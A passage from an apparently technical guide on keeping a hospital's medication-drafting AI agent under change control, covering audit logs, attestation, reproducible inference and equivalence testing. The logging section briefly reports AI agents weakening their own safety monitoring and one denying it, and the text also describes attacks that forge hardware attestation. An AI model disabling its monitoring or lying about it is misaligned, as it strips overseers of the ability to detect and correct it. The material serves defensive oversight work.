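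Honest people also make false entries. When Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug, they believed they had fixed the underlying fault. An entry saying so would have been sincere but wrong. A later reader can judge such a belief from test evidence, but not from an explanation that only states it.

A log can also give the wrong time for a change. If a witness signed a root at noon, the signature proves that every entry under that root existed by noon, but not that each change happened at the time given in its entry. Someone could have released a prompt on Monday and logged it on Wednesday. To limit this, the storage system's report should include the time that system recorded for the change.

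**Entries that nobody reads.** Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, because tampering in a log that nobody examines goes undetected. Spot checks are a poor substitute. If ten entries are false and an auditor reads a random 5 per cent of the log, the auditor misses all ten about 60 per cent of the time. The hospital makes few enough updates for software to check them all. Each release should have an approval that

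- covers the same hash
- has an earlier time
- includes every ward where the prompt went live
- comes from someone other than the author.

The last condition enforces separation of duties. If the engineer releases the prompt to every ward during the one-week trial, the hash matches but the scope doesn't, so the software raises an alarm. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar rule for high-risk systems, under which no release may be completed without a prior approval in the log. Comparing the log afterwards is still worthwhile, since someone may have bypassed the rule. The alarm also has to reach someone outside the engineering team who has the authority to stop the agent.

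If all four premises held, nobody could change a component without the approvers finding out. The agent's behaviour could still change in a way they didn't expect, as GPT-4o's did after an update that OpenAI had tested and approved. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not which caused which. The hospital could see that drafts worsened two days after a prompt change, but it would have to rerun its cases with the old prompt to find out whether the change was the cause.

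### Legal duties and privacy

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a legal category that includes much medical software, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, which are changes large enough that the earlier approval may no longer cover the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require hashes, signatures or a blockchain. An ordinary editable log could therefore satisfy its wording but prove little in a dispute.

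Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is too short for records of changes. Anthropic's workaround stayed in place for about eight months, so a log kept for only six would no longer have had the entry explaining the workaround when engineers removed it. The Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of changes made over the system's life. A hospital should keep its own change entries for as long as it uses the agent, and afterwards for as long as a patient could bring a claim. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that covers which events to record and how to describe them.

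Long retention conflicts with privacy law, which can require an organisation to delete personal data it no longer needs. The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by keeping two logs. The change log has few entries and needs almost no patient data, so the hospital can keep it for years. The log of drafts contains a lot of patient data, so it needs stricter access controls and an earlier deletion date, subject to the rules on medical records.

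Replacing patient details with hashes does not make the log of drafts anonymous. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit patient numbers, so someone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the one that matches. The Flight Recorder instead encrypts the full content, stores it separately and puts only its hash in the chain. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three drafts out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those drafts.

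Deleting an event's key should make its content unreadable while leaving the chain intact. In the Flight Recorder, however, the software derives each event's key from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key can recreate the deleted one. To erase one patient's draft, the hospital would have to destroy the batch key and re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep. A separate random key for each draft would avoid this, but the hospital would have to store many more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys counts as erasure under European law.

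Crosby and Wallach offer a way to delete old entries and prove that no others were deleted. The hospital could give each entry a deletion date and include in each node of the tree the later of the two dates beneath it. Once a node's date has passed, the hospital can delete everything under that node and keep only its hash and date. An auditor can then confirm from the remaining tree that every deleted entry was due for deletion.

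Staff have an interest in privacy too. A log of every pharmacist's decisions would let managers rank pharmacists by speed, which would encourage pharmacists to approve drafts without reading them. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and recommend also logging who reads the log.

### Changes to logging itself

Changes to logging need the strictest control because they can hide every other kind of change. Someone who can stop the log from recording permissions can conceal a new permission without forging an entry. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while doing other tasks and that one of them then denied it.

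Most harmful changes to logging will look like maintenance. An engineer might shorten retention to save disk space, record one draft in ten to reduce load, or filter out messages that seem repetitive. A software upgrade might rename the field "approval" to "approved_by". The program that compares releases with approvals could then find nothing to compare and report no problems, as it would if every release had been approved.

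The hospital should therefore treat any change to its logging as a change to a safeguard. This includes changes to what it logs, where the entries go, how long it keeps them and who can read them. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve each change, and neither the agent nor any coding agent should have permission to make one. The old logging should record the change before it takes effect, then run alongside the new logging for a week or two so that staff can compare the entries from both. Each month, the safety lead can test the comparison program by releasing an unapproved change in the test environment and checking that the alarm sounds.

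The hospital also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. Updates can nearly always wait, so its servers should refuse them until logging resumes. Drafting is harder to interrupt on a busy morning, so the agent's software could store entries locally for a few minutes, then stop the agent and hand drafting back to the pharmacists. If the agent carried on indefinitely without a log, someone could avoid being recorded by making the log fail.

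## Checking that the approved system is the one running

A hospital that asks whether the approved agent is still running may want to know whether the servers have loaded the same files, or whether the agent still behaves as it did at approval. These are separate questions, because an updated model might give the same draft on every stored case, and the approved files might give two different drafts for one patient.

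The hospital can't check its current model's files, because the provider holds them. If it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on rented servers, it could check each step from the published files to the running system.

### Signing the files

A model comes as a set of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments, or tokens, that the model processes. Changing the tokenizer would alter the model's input even if the weights stayed the same.

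*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign the whole set of files at once. A program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. After downloading the model, the hospital recomputes the hashes and checks the signature to detect any change to the files or the manifest. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the specification for all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025.

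The hospital can list its system prompt, agent software and drug list in a second manifest and sign that with its release key.

### How the files were made

A valid signature shows who released the files, but not whether an attacker tampered with them before the publisher signed. A provenance record gives evidence about that earlier stage. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean distinguishes the model signature from SLSA provenance, which describes how the model was built (SLSA is a framework for securing software builds). Both can use the in-toto format, which attaches a signed claim to a file's hash. For the agent's software, the provenance claim might be that a particular build server compiled a particular version of the source code. The build server should sign this record itself, just as the test server signs its results.

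A compromised build server could still sign a false record. Reproducible builds address this problem. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls a build reproducible if anyone using the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical result. Two organisations can then build the software separately and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to compromise both.

The hospital could do this for its agent software, but not realistically for the model. It would need the training data, which developers often can't legally share, and the same software, hardware and sequence of random numbers. It would also have to pay for the training again. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, so exact retraining is possible in principle. In practice, the hospital can confirm that it has the published weights, but has to trust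 the developer's account of the training.

### Attesting to what a server has loaded

Checking files when they arrive doesn't show what a server is running a month later. Attestation provides a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical check has five steps:

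1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware and its built-in software hash each component before running it. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The hospital's computer sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with an attestation key.
4. The hospital's computer checks that the chip maker certified the key and that the measurements match the approved ones.
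5. It encrypts the patient's data so that only the environment it has just checked can read it. Without this step, the operator could let an approved server answer the check and then send the data to a different one.

The measurements normally cover the software that starts the system, not the hundreds of gigabytes of weights it loads afterwards. That software therefore has to hash the weights and load them only if the hash matches the approved value.

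### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for AI requests that need larger models than a phone can run. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple says that a user's device sends data only to servers that "can cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". Apple lists the measurements of every production release in a public append-only log, which outsiders can check with Merkle proofs. If Apple installed an unlisted version on a server, users' devices would not send data to that server.

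Apple also publishes the software itself so that researchers can compare it with the log. In a statement reproduced in a ComputerBase forum post, Apple says it will do this within 90 days of a release entering the log, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

The log lets the public see that an update exists, but doesn't let a user reject it, because the device accepts any listed release. The hospital's computers should follow a stricter rule and accept a release only if it is both in the provider's log and on the hospital's list of releases it has tested.

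Other companies sell the hardware for a similar arrangement. Google announced confidential servers with NVIDIA H100 chips in May 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. The hospital could run its open-weight model on such servers but would have to set up the log and the checks itself.

### Why the same files can give different answers

Even if every attestation is genuine and the temperature is zero, the agent's drafts can vary. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

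A model's output can vary for the same input because the server processes requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, identified this cause in September 2025. It also showed that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

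Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". He then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical.

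Results also depend on the type of chip and the software libraries. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found identical results on A100 chips at two hosting companies, but moving between two versions of NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. Ordinary serving software repeated its calculations exactly when Cankaya fixed

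- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order. A hospital that logs these five items, along with the sampling settings and random seed, could later recompute a disputed draft exactly, even without batch-invariant kernels.

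### The cost in speed

In He's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer, with the improved batch-invariant kernels. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead in a large released model.

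Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept faster kernels and fixed only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. After they tuned the system for each workload, each token took 4 to 17 per cent longer than normal. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Xin and colleagues also found that, in SGLang's normal mode, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems. A slowdown of 4 to 17 per cent matters little to a hospital whose drafts wait for a pharmacist anyway.

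However, turning on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. On one small model, three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every test. On another, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. Some of these mismatches might not have changed the output text, because the tests compared the exact scores the model gave to possible next tokens. Qin and colleagues then built an engine with computer-checked proofs that such variations can't change its results, assuming that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A deterministic system can still be wrong, and it would then repeat the same error, such as a tenfold dose, every time.

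### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Someone else with the weights can rerun a sample of requests to check which model answered them. If both sides can reproduce the calculation exactly, any difference shows that something has changed. Otherwise, the checker has to allow for rounding differences.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this with a method called Token-DiFR. To choose a token, many serving programs add random noise to the score of each candidate and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can regenerate it. If the provider reported token *t*, the checker computes

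*d* = max*ᵢ*(*sᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*) − (*sₜ* + *Tgₜ*)

where *sᵢ* is the checker's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. If both sides choose the same token, *d* is zero. A small rounding difference may swap two nearly tied tokens, which gives a small *d*, while a different model produces larger gaps more often. The checker averages *d* over many tokens and compares the result with the range from trusted servers. Checking is faster than generating, because the checker can process the whole answer at once.

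With honest servers, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and counted only results with at most 1 per cent false alarms. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. On one model, the standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when hardware and software matched, but not when the trusted range included different types of chip. A hospital that ran one check a day at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have to investigate about four false alarms a year.

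*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider instead records some of the model's internal values as it runs. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest values from the last layer into 258 bytes. Large values are less sensitive to rounding, so a checker can recompute them on a different type of chip. The main test rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (their rough size). At most 28 differed in honest runs on various chips and software, while hidden changes to the prompt altered at least 67.

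TOPLOC made no errors in tests of whether it could detect a different model, prompt or numerical precision. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the same results, so the error rate on new cases could be higher. They also expect small prompt edits and slight retraining to be much harder to detect. A more basic weakness, according to Karvonen and colleagues, is that the recorded values don't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate the text with a cheaper model, then run the approved model over it once to produce the right values. Token-DiFR makes this harder because the tokens must also match the seed.

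The number of records to check depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of records is false, a random sample of *k* records includes at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96 per cent chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. If 5 per cent of the hospital's requests went to another model, 59 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Both figures assume that one record is enough to reveal the problem. This is true of exact recomputation, but Token-DiFR usually has to pool many tokens.

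All these methods require the model's weights, so only the provider or an auditor it trusts could check a closed model. The provider would still benefit from checking its own system. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR partly to catch faults like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show, without revealing the weights, that the provider used the approved model. But Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model.

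### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the hardware behind attestation. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The memory encryption on Intel and AMD chips is deterministic, as SC Media explains, so repeated data can produce recognisable patterns. The researchers used these patterns to extract attestation keys, which an attacker can use to sign any measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The stolen keys also let the researchers bypass NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads.

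Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks, and neither plans a fix. These attacks require access to the machine, which excludes most hackers but not the provider and its data-centre staff, the people the hospital wants to check. Attestation is therefore good evidence against mistakes and remote attackers, but weaker evidence against a provider determined to cheat. It is still useful because many silent changes are accidents. The hospital can also have a different company host the servers and recompute a sample of drafts. Recomputing can reveal a substitute model even if the attestation is forged, because the substitute would not produce the approved model's tokens.

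Attestation also depends on the chip maker, which certifies the keys. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD used an insecure hash to check updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An attacker could load malicious microcode on machines whose attestation customers relied on. The hospital can refuse chips that lack the latest security updates, but it can't rule out undiscovered flaws or a maker that certifies a false key. In Apple's system, Apple designs the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and maintains the log. Recomputing outputs on another maker's hardware gives independent evidence. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduced several NVIDIA chips' calculations for parts of a small model.

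### What attestation leaves out

Attestation covers the software that the hardware measured, which is only part of the hospital's baseline. Two servers with identical measurements can draft different orders because one has an extra note in its memory, retrieved a newer page from a drug reference, or loaded different settings after its software started. CrowdStrike's sensor would have passed an attestation check on the morning of the 2024 outage, because the file that crashed the computers was new content for an unchanged program.

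The hospital can have the measured software hash the prompt, settings, drug list, memory snapshot and retrieved text, and sign those hashes together with each draft. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system yet signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data, so the hospital would have to build this itself. The hospital could compare the hashes of the prompt and drug list with its baseline and block any draft that used the wrong version. A patient's record has no approved version to compare with, so its hash can show only what the agent read, not whether the information was correct.

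## Testing and proving that behaviour is unchanged

Attestation and recomputed outputs help the hospital confirm that the approved files are still running. A planned update changes those files, so the hospital has to check whether the new version still behaves like the approved one.

### What counts as unchanged

Two versions are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike, to within a stated margin, on a stated range of inputs. A supplier's claim that a new model "performs like the old one" isn't definite until someone specifies the margin and the inputs, for example "to within two percentage points of the old error rate, on orders for adult inpatients". Equality is a much stronger claim because it requires identical drafts, and even the approved agent's drafts vary from run to run.

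Let *p* again be the error rate at approval, *q* the rate now and *δ* the margin. Equivalence requires −*δ* < *q* − *p* < *δ*. Non-inferiority requires only *q* − *p* < *δ*, so the new version may be better by any amount but not worse by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, shows how much the choice matters. A model that was better than the humans passed the non-inferiority test 98.4 per cent of the time, but 3 per cent of the time when the test also required that the model not be better by more than the margin.

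For tenfold dose errors, the hospital wants a non-inferiority test, because a decrease is welcome. An equivalence test suits behaviour that pharmacists have adapted to, such as how often the agent leaves a dose blank for them to fill in. If the agent leaves fewer blanks it may be guessing, and if it leaves more it creates work.

Failing to find a difference does not prove either claim. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the versions are the same, and a small sample rarely gives enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives an example from Knopov's own work. Two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but Knopov had trained only two models with each method. An equivalence test could not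 confirm that the methods matched, and with so few models it had only about a 3 per cent chance of doing so. For an 80 per cent chance, Knopov would have needed about 12 models per method, even if the methods were identical.

Unlike an ordinary test, an equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least *δ* and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. The hospital calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for *q* − *p* and checks that all of it lies between −*δ* and *δ*. If the margin is two points, an interval from −0.5 to 1.2 points establishes equivalence. An interval from −1.5 to 3.1 points does not, because it extends beyond the margin, even though it contains zero and an ordinary test would report "no significant difference".

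The hospital has to set the margin before it sees the results, because anyone setting it afterwards could make it wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own data and therefore does not claim equivalence. In one comparison, the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, a result the paper treats as inconclusive.

### How many cases it takes

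If the new version's true rate of serious dose errors were *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. With *r* = 0.1 per cent and *n* = 3,000, this chance is just under 5 per cent, so if no such errors occur, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so the hospital's 1,000 stored cases can show at best that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the agent drafts 100,000 orders a year, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 300 serious errors a year.

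The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 patients' records 30 times each produces 3,000 drafts but covers only 100 patients. Knopov and Shvai similarly distinguish variation between training runs, which only more runs can average out, from variation between test items, which calls for a larger test set. More runs on the same test set also can't show whether the set favours one version.

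Detecting a small decline takes thousands of trials as well. Suppose the share of drafts that need no edits falls from 80 to 77 per cent, a drop about as large as the one that several weeks of Anthropic's tests missed. The number of trials needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop if it is real (the test's power). The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the drop. Because the size is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials.

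Establishing equivalence takes no fewer trials. If both versions truly succeed 80 per cent of the time, the hospital needs about 3,050 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of confirming that their success rates are within three percentage points of each other. For a margin of one point, it needs about 27,400 of each.

The hospital needs fewer cases if it gives both versions the same ones. Only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better. If the new version gets 6.5 per cent of cases wrong that the old one got right, and 3.5 per cent right that the old one got wrong, accuracy again drops by three points, but about 870 cases are enough to detect it.

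Pharmacists can't mark thousands of drafts for every update, so the hospital may use another language model as a judge. If the judge's provider updates it between two approvals, the scores may change even though the drafts are no worse. The hospital should therefore treat the judge's version as a configuration item. When the judge changes, the hospital should have the new one rescore the stored drafts from the last approval, and have pharmacists mark a sample of both the stored and the new drafts.

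### Cases that the update breaks

Two versions of a system can both have an average accuracy of 90 per cent and still disagree on 20 per cent of cases, if the new version's errors all fall on cases that the old one got right. Such errors are called negative flips. A test of equivalence therefore needs to limit negative flips as well as the change in average accuracy.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Sijie Yan and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. *MUSCLE* later applied the idea to language models and proposed training a small add-on that keeps the updated model close to the old one on answers the old one got right. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent. The method requires access to train the model, so the hospital would have to ask its provider to apply it.

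Published regression rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives a larger figure when the old version was weak. One update to a Mistral model raised its score on a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved. That is 55 per cent by Sheng and Lu's measure and about 5 per cent of the whole set.

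Some apparent changes between versions are ordinary variation between runs. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had each version answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, then looked for questions whose share of correct answers had changed by more than measurement error. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small models from Meta, the average score rose by 1.6 points. Cacioli classified 11.0 per cent of questions as reliably better and 10.3 per cent as reliably worse, with the losses concentrated in physics. Comparing one answer per version missed 42 per cent of the questions classified as changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were on questions classified as unchanged.

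Cacioli's figures probably overstate the number of real changes. The method applies one threshold to every question, and for the Llama models a shift of two correct answers in ten exceeds it. If both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone would produce a shift that large in about half of all comparisons. However, half of the questions classified as changed shifted by at least five answers in ten, which chance would produce only about 4 per cent of the time even for such a question. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the number of worsened questions was distinguishable from chance for Llama, but not for a similar update to a Qwen model.

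The hospital can follow the same approach with fewer runs. It tests each stored case once on both versions, then reruns every apparent flip ten or twenty times, along with a random sample of the cases that seemed unchanged. A pharmacist reads the flips that remain and looks for anything they have in common, such as poor kidney function.

An update to another component can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them when an organisation replaces its retriever, the program that finds documents for the model to read. If the hospital replaces the search behind its drug lookup, it should run the same comparison, even though the model hasn't changed.

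Sheng and Lu had little success with keeping the old model as a safeguard for risky requests. In three trials, they sent back to the old model the 10 per cent of requests whose answers looked most likely to change. Accuracy rose clearly in one trial, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model corrected about as many errors as it introduced. They had also chosen the signal for picking these requests after seeing the results.

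### Slow decline through repeated approvals

Suppose the hospital accepts any update that is no more than two points worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, and the agent would end up ten points worse than the version the hospital first approved. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

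*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated successive updates to diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and did not lower the other by more than five points. In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version accepted nearly nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79 to 72 per cent.

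The simplest remedy is to compare every proposal with the original version, which kept both measures at about 78 per cent in that simulation. Apart from statistical error, the total loss can't exceed one margin, regardless of the number of updates. But this policy does not protect later improvements. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Any version better than the weak original could pass, so the software ended at 75 per cent under this policy but reached about 80 per cent under the other testing policies.

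Feng and colleagues proposed a stricter policy, in which an update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If the hospital tests ten unacceptable updates and each has a 5 per cent chance of being approved, the chance that at least one is approved is about 40 per cent. To limit this risk, the policy sets an error budget, which is a fixed allowance for bad approvals. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and that part is restored only after a set period. A variant increases the allowance when an update proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

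Both policies prevented bio-creep in both simulations, and the software still reached about 80 per cent in the simulation with improving proposals. However, the policies were slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was about 75 to 76 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when the software only had to match the latest version.

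These results come from simulations in which the patients mostly stayed the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, the stricter policy ended at 63 per cent, while software that never changed ended at 77 per cent. The earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses that limitation.

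The hospital updates its agent only a few times a year, so it can use a simpler rule: compare each candidate with the version it first approved and with the best version since. It has to save the original drafts and scores, because the provider may retire the original model. It also needs new cases for each round, because engineers who adjust a prompt until the agent passes the stored cases may improve it only on those cases. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on data collected after a version was proposed.

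### Shadow runs and staged release

Stored cases include only the situations that somebody thought to store. In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of every live request and writes a draft that no pharmacist sees, while the old version continues to serve the pharmacists. The hospital can then compare the two versions on current patients without exposing them to the new version's mistakes. Engineers have to keep the shadow version from writing to the pharmacists' queue or to the old version's memory.

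A shadow run can't show how people will react to the new version. If it explains its doses more fluently, pharmacists may check them less carefully, and more errors could reach patients even though the drafts contain no more errors than before. The hospital can discover this only by releasing the update, so it starts with one ward.

Evidence from one ward accumulates slowly. If the ward produces 60 drafts a day, a week without a serious error shows only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 0.7 per cent. Showing that it is probably below 0.1 per cent would take 50 days without one. A short trial is good at finding faults that appear often and immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not rare ones. It can also miss a common fault that nobody measures, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o missed the model's sycophancy. A week's trial on a surgical ward provides no evidence about how the system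 performs for children.

Before the release, the hospital should write down which errors will trigger a rollback and when staff will review the results. If they check every morning and act the first time the figures cross a threshold, they will raise far more false alarms than a single test would. Feng and colleagues used group sequential tests, which divide the permitted error rate among the planned reviews.

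After missing the 3 per cent drop, Anthropic promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before wider release. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt.

### Proof for every input in a region

Tests check a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Differential verification calculates a limit on how far the outputs of two neural networks can differ anywhere in a given region of inputs. The networks are *ε*-equivalent if their outputs, *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*), differ by less than *ε* for every input *x* in the region.

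Suppose the old network multiplies its input *x* by 2.00, the new one multiplies it by 1.99, and *x* lies between 0 and 1. A tool that analyses each network separately calculates that the old output is between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 1.99, so it can only show that they differ by at most 2. If a tool instead tracks the difference between the two outputs, it gets 0.01 × *x*, which is never more than 0.01.

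*ReluDiff* (2020) applies this idea to whole networks. It pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and computes lower and upper limits on their difference, layer by layer. The difficult step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If both neurons stay positive throughout the region, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both stay negative, it becomes zero. If a neuron can be either, the tool has to approximate, which widens the limits. When the final limits are too wide, it splits the region and analyses each part again.

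*NeuroDiff* (2020) uses closer approximations and assigns separate symbols to the differences at some uncertain neurons, so that errors can cancel in later layers. One test compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a copy whose weights were rounded from 32 to 16 bits. Each tool had to prove that no output would change by more than 1, whatever values a chosen set of pixels took. With 21 pixels allowed to vary, NeuroDiff completed all 100 proofs and an improved version of ReluDiff completed 30. With 27 pixels, NeuroDiff completed 83 and the improved ReluDiff completed none.

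*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer tool, VeryDiff. It represents each set of possible values as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre plus adjustable amounts in fixed directions. Both networks and their difference share the same adjustable amounts, so the tool tracks how the values move together. VeryDiff compared small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision against versions of the same networks with some neurons removed. Of 306 checks, 150 proved equivalence and 153 found a counterexample.

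Two *ε*-equivalent networks can still make different decisions, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between two networks does not help to prove that they always make the same choice. They proposed a weaker property, that the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one is sufficiently confident. On networks that classify particles, VeryDiff proved this in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since adapted the method to prove that small disturbances to the input can't change a network's answer.

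The largest network in NeuroDiff's tests had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about four million weights, and VeryDiff's largest had three such layers. A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 2,000 times larger than NeuroDiff's largest network. The difficulty also grows faster than the size. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two ReLU networks always make the same choice is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, so they may fail to prove something true.

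Differential verification has other limits besides network size. It works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, but a provider's next model may share neither. It also needs a defined region of inputs to check. For an image, that region could be every version in which each pixel varies by up to three shades of grey, but there is no comparable way to describe every possible patient record. Finally, each fragment of text a language model generates becomes part of its input, so one changed fragment can alter the rest of the draft.

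Even for small networks, the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that current equivalence tools lack a principled argument that their results still hold when real computers round numbers. The hospital can use proof for its permission policies, and perhaps for a small network that estimates kidney function from a few measurements. It has to rely on tests for the language model.

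### Looking inside for changes nobody thought to test

A test can detect only the kinds of change its author had in mind. Model diffing compares the internal workings of two models to find differences without deciding in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though nobody has tested that.

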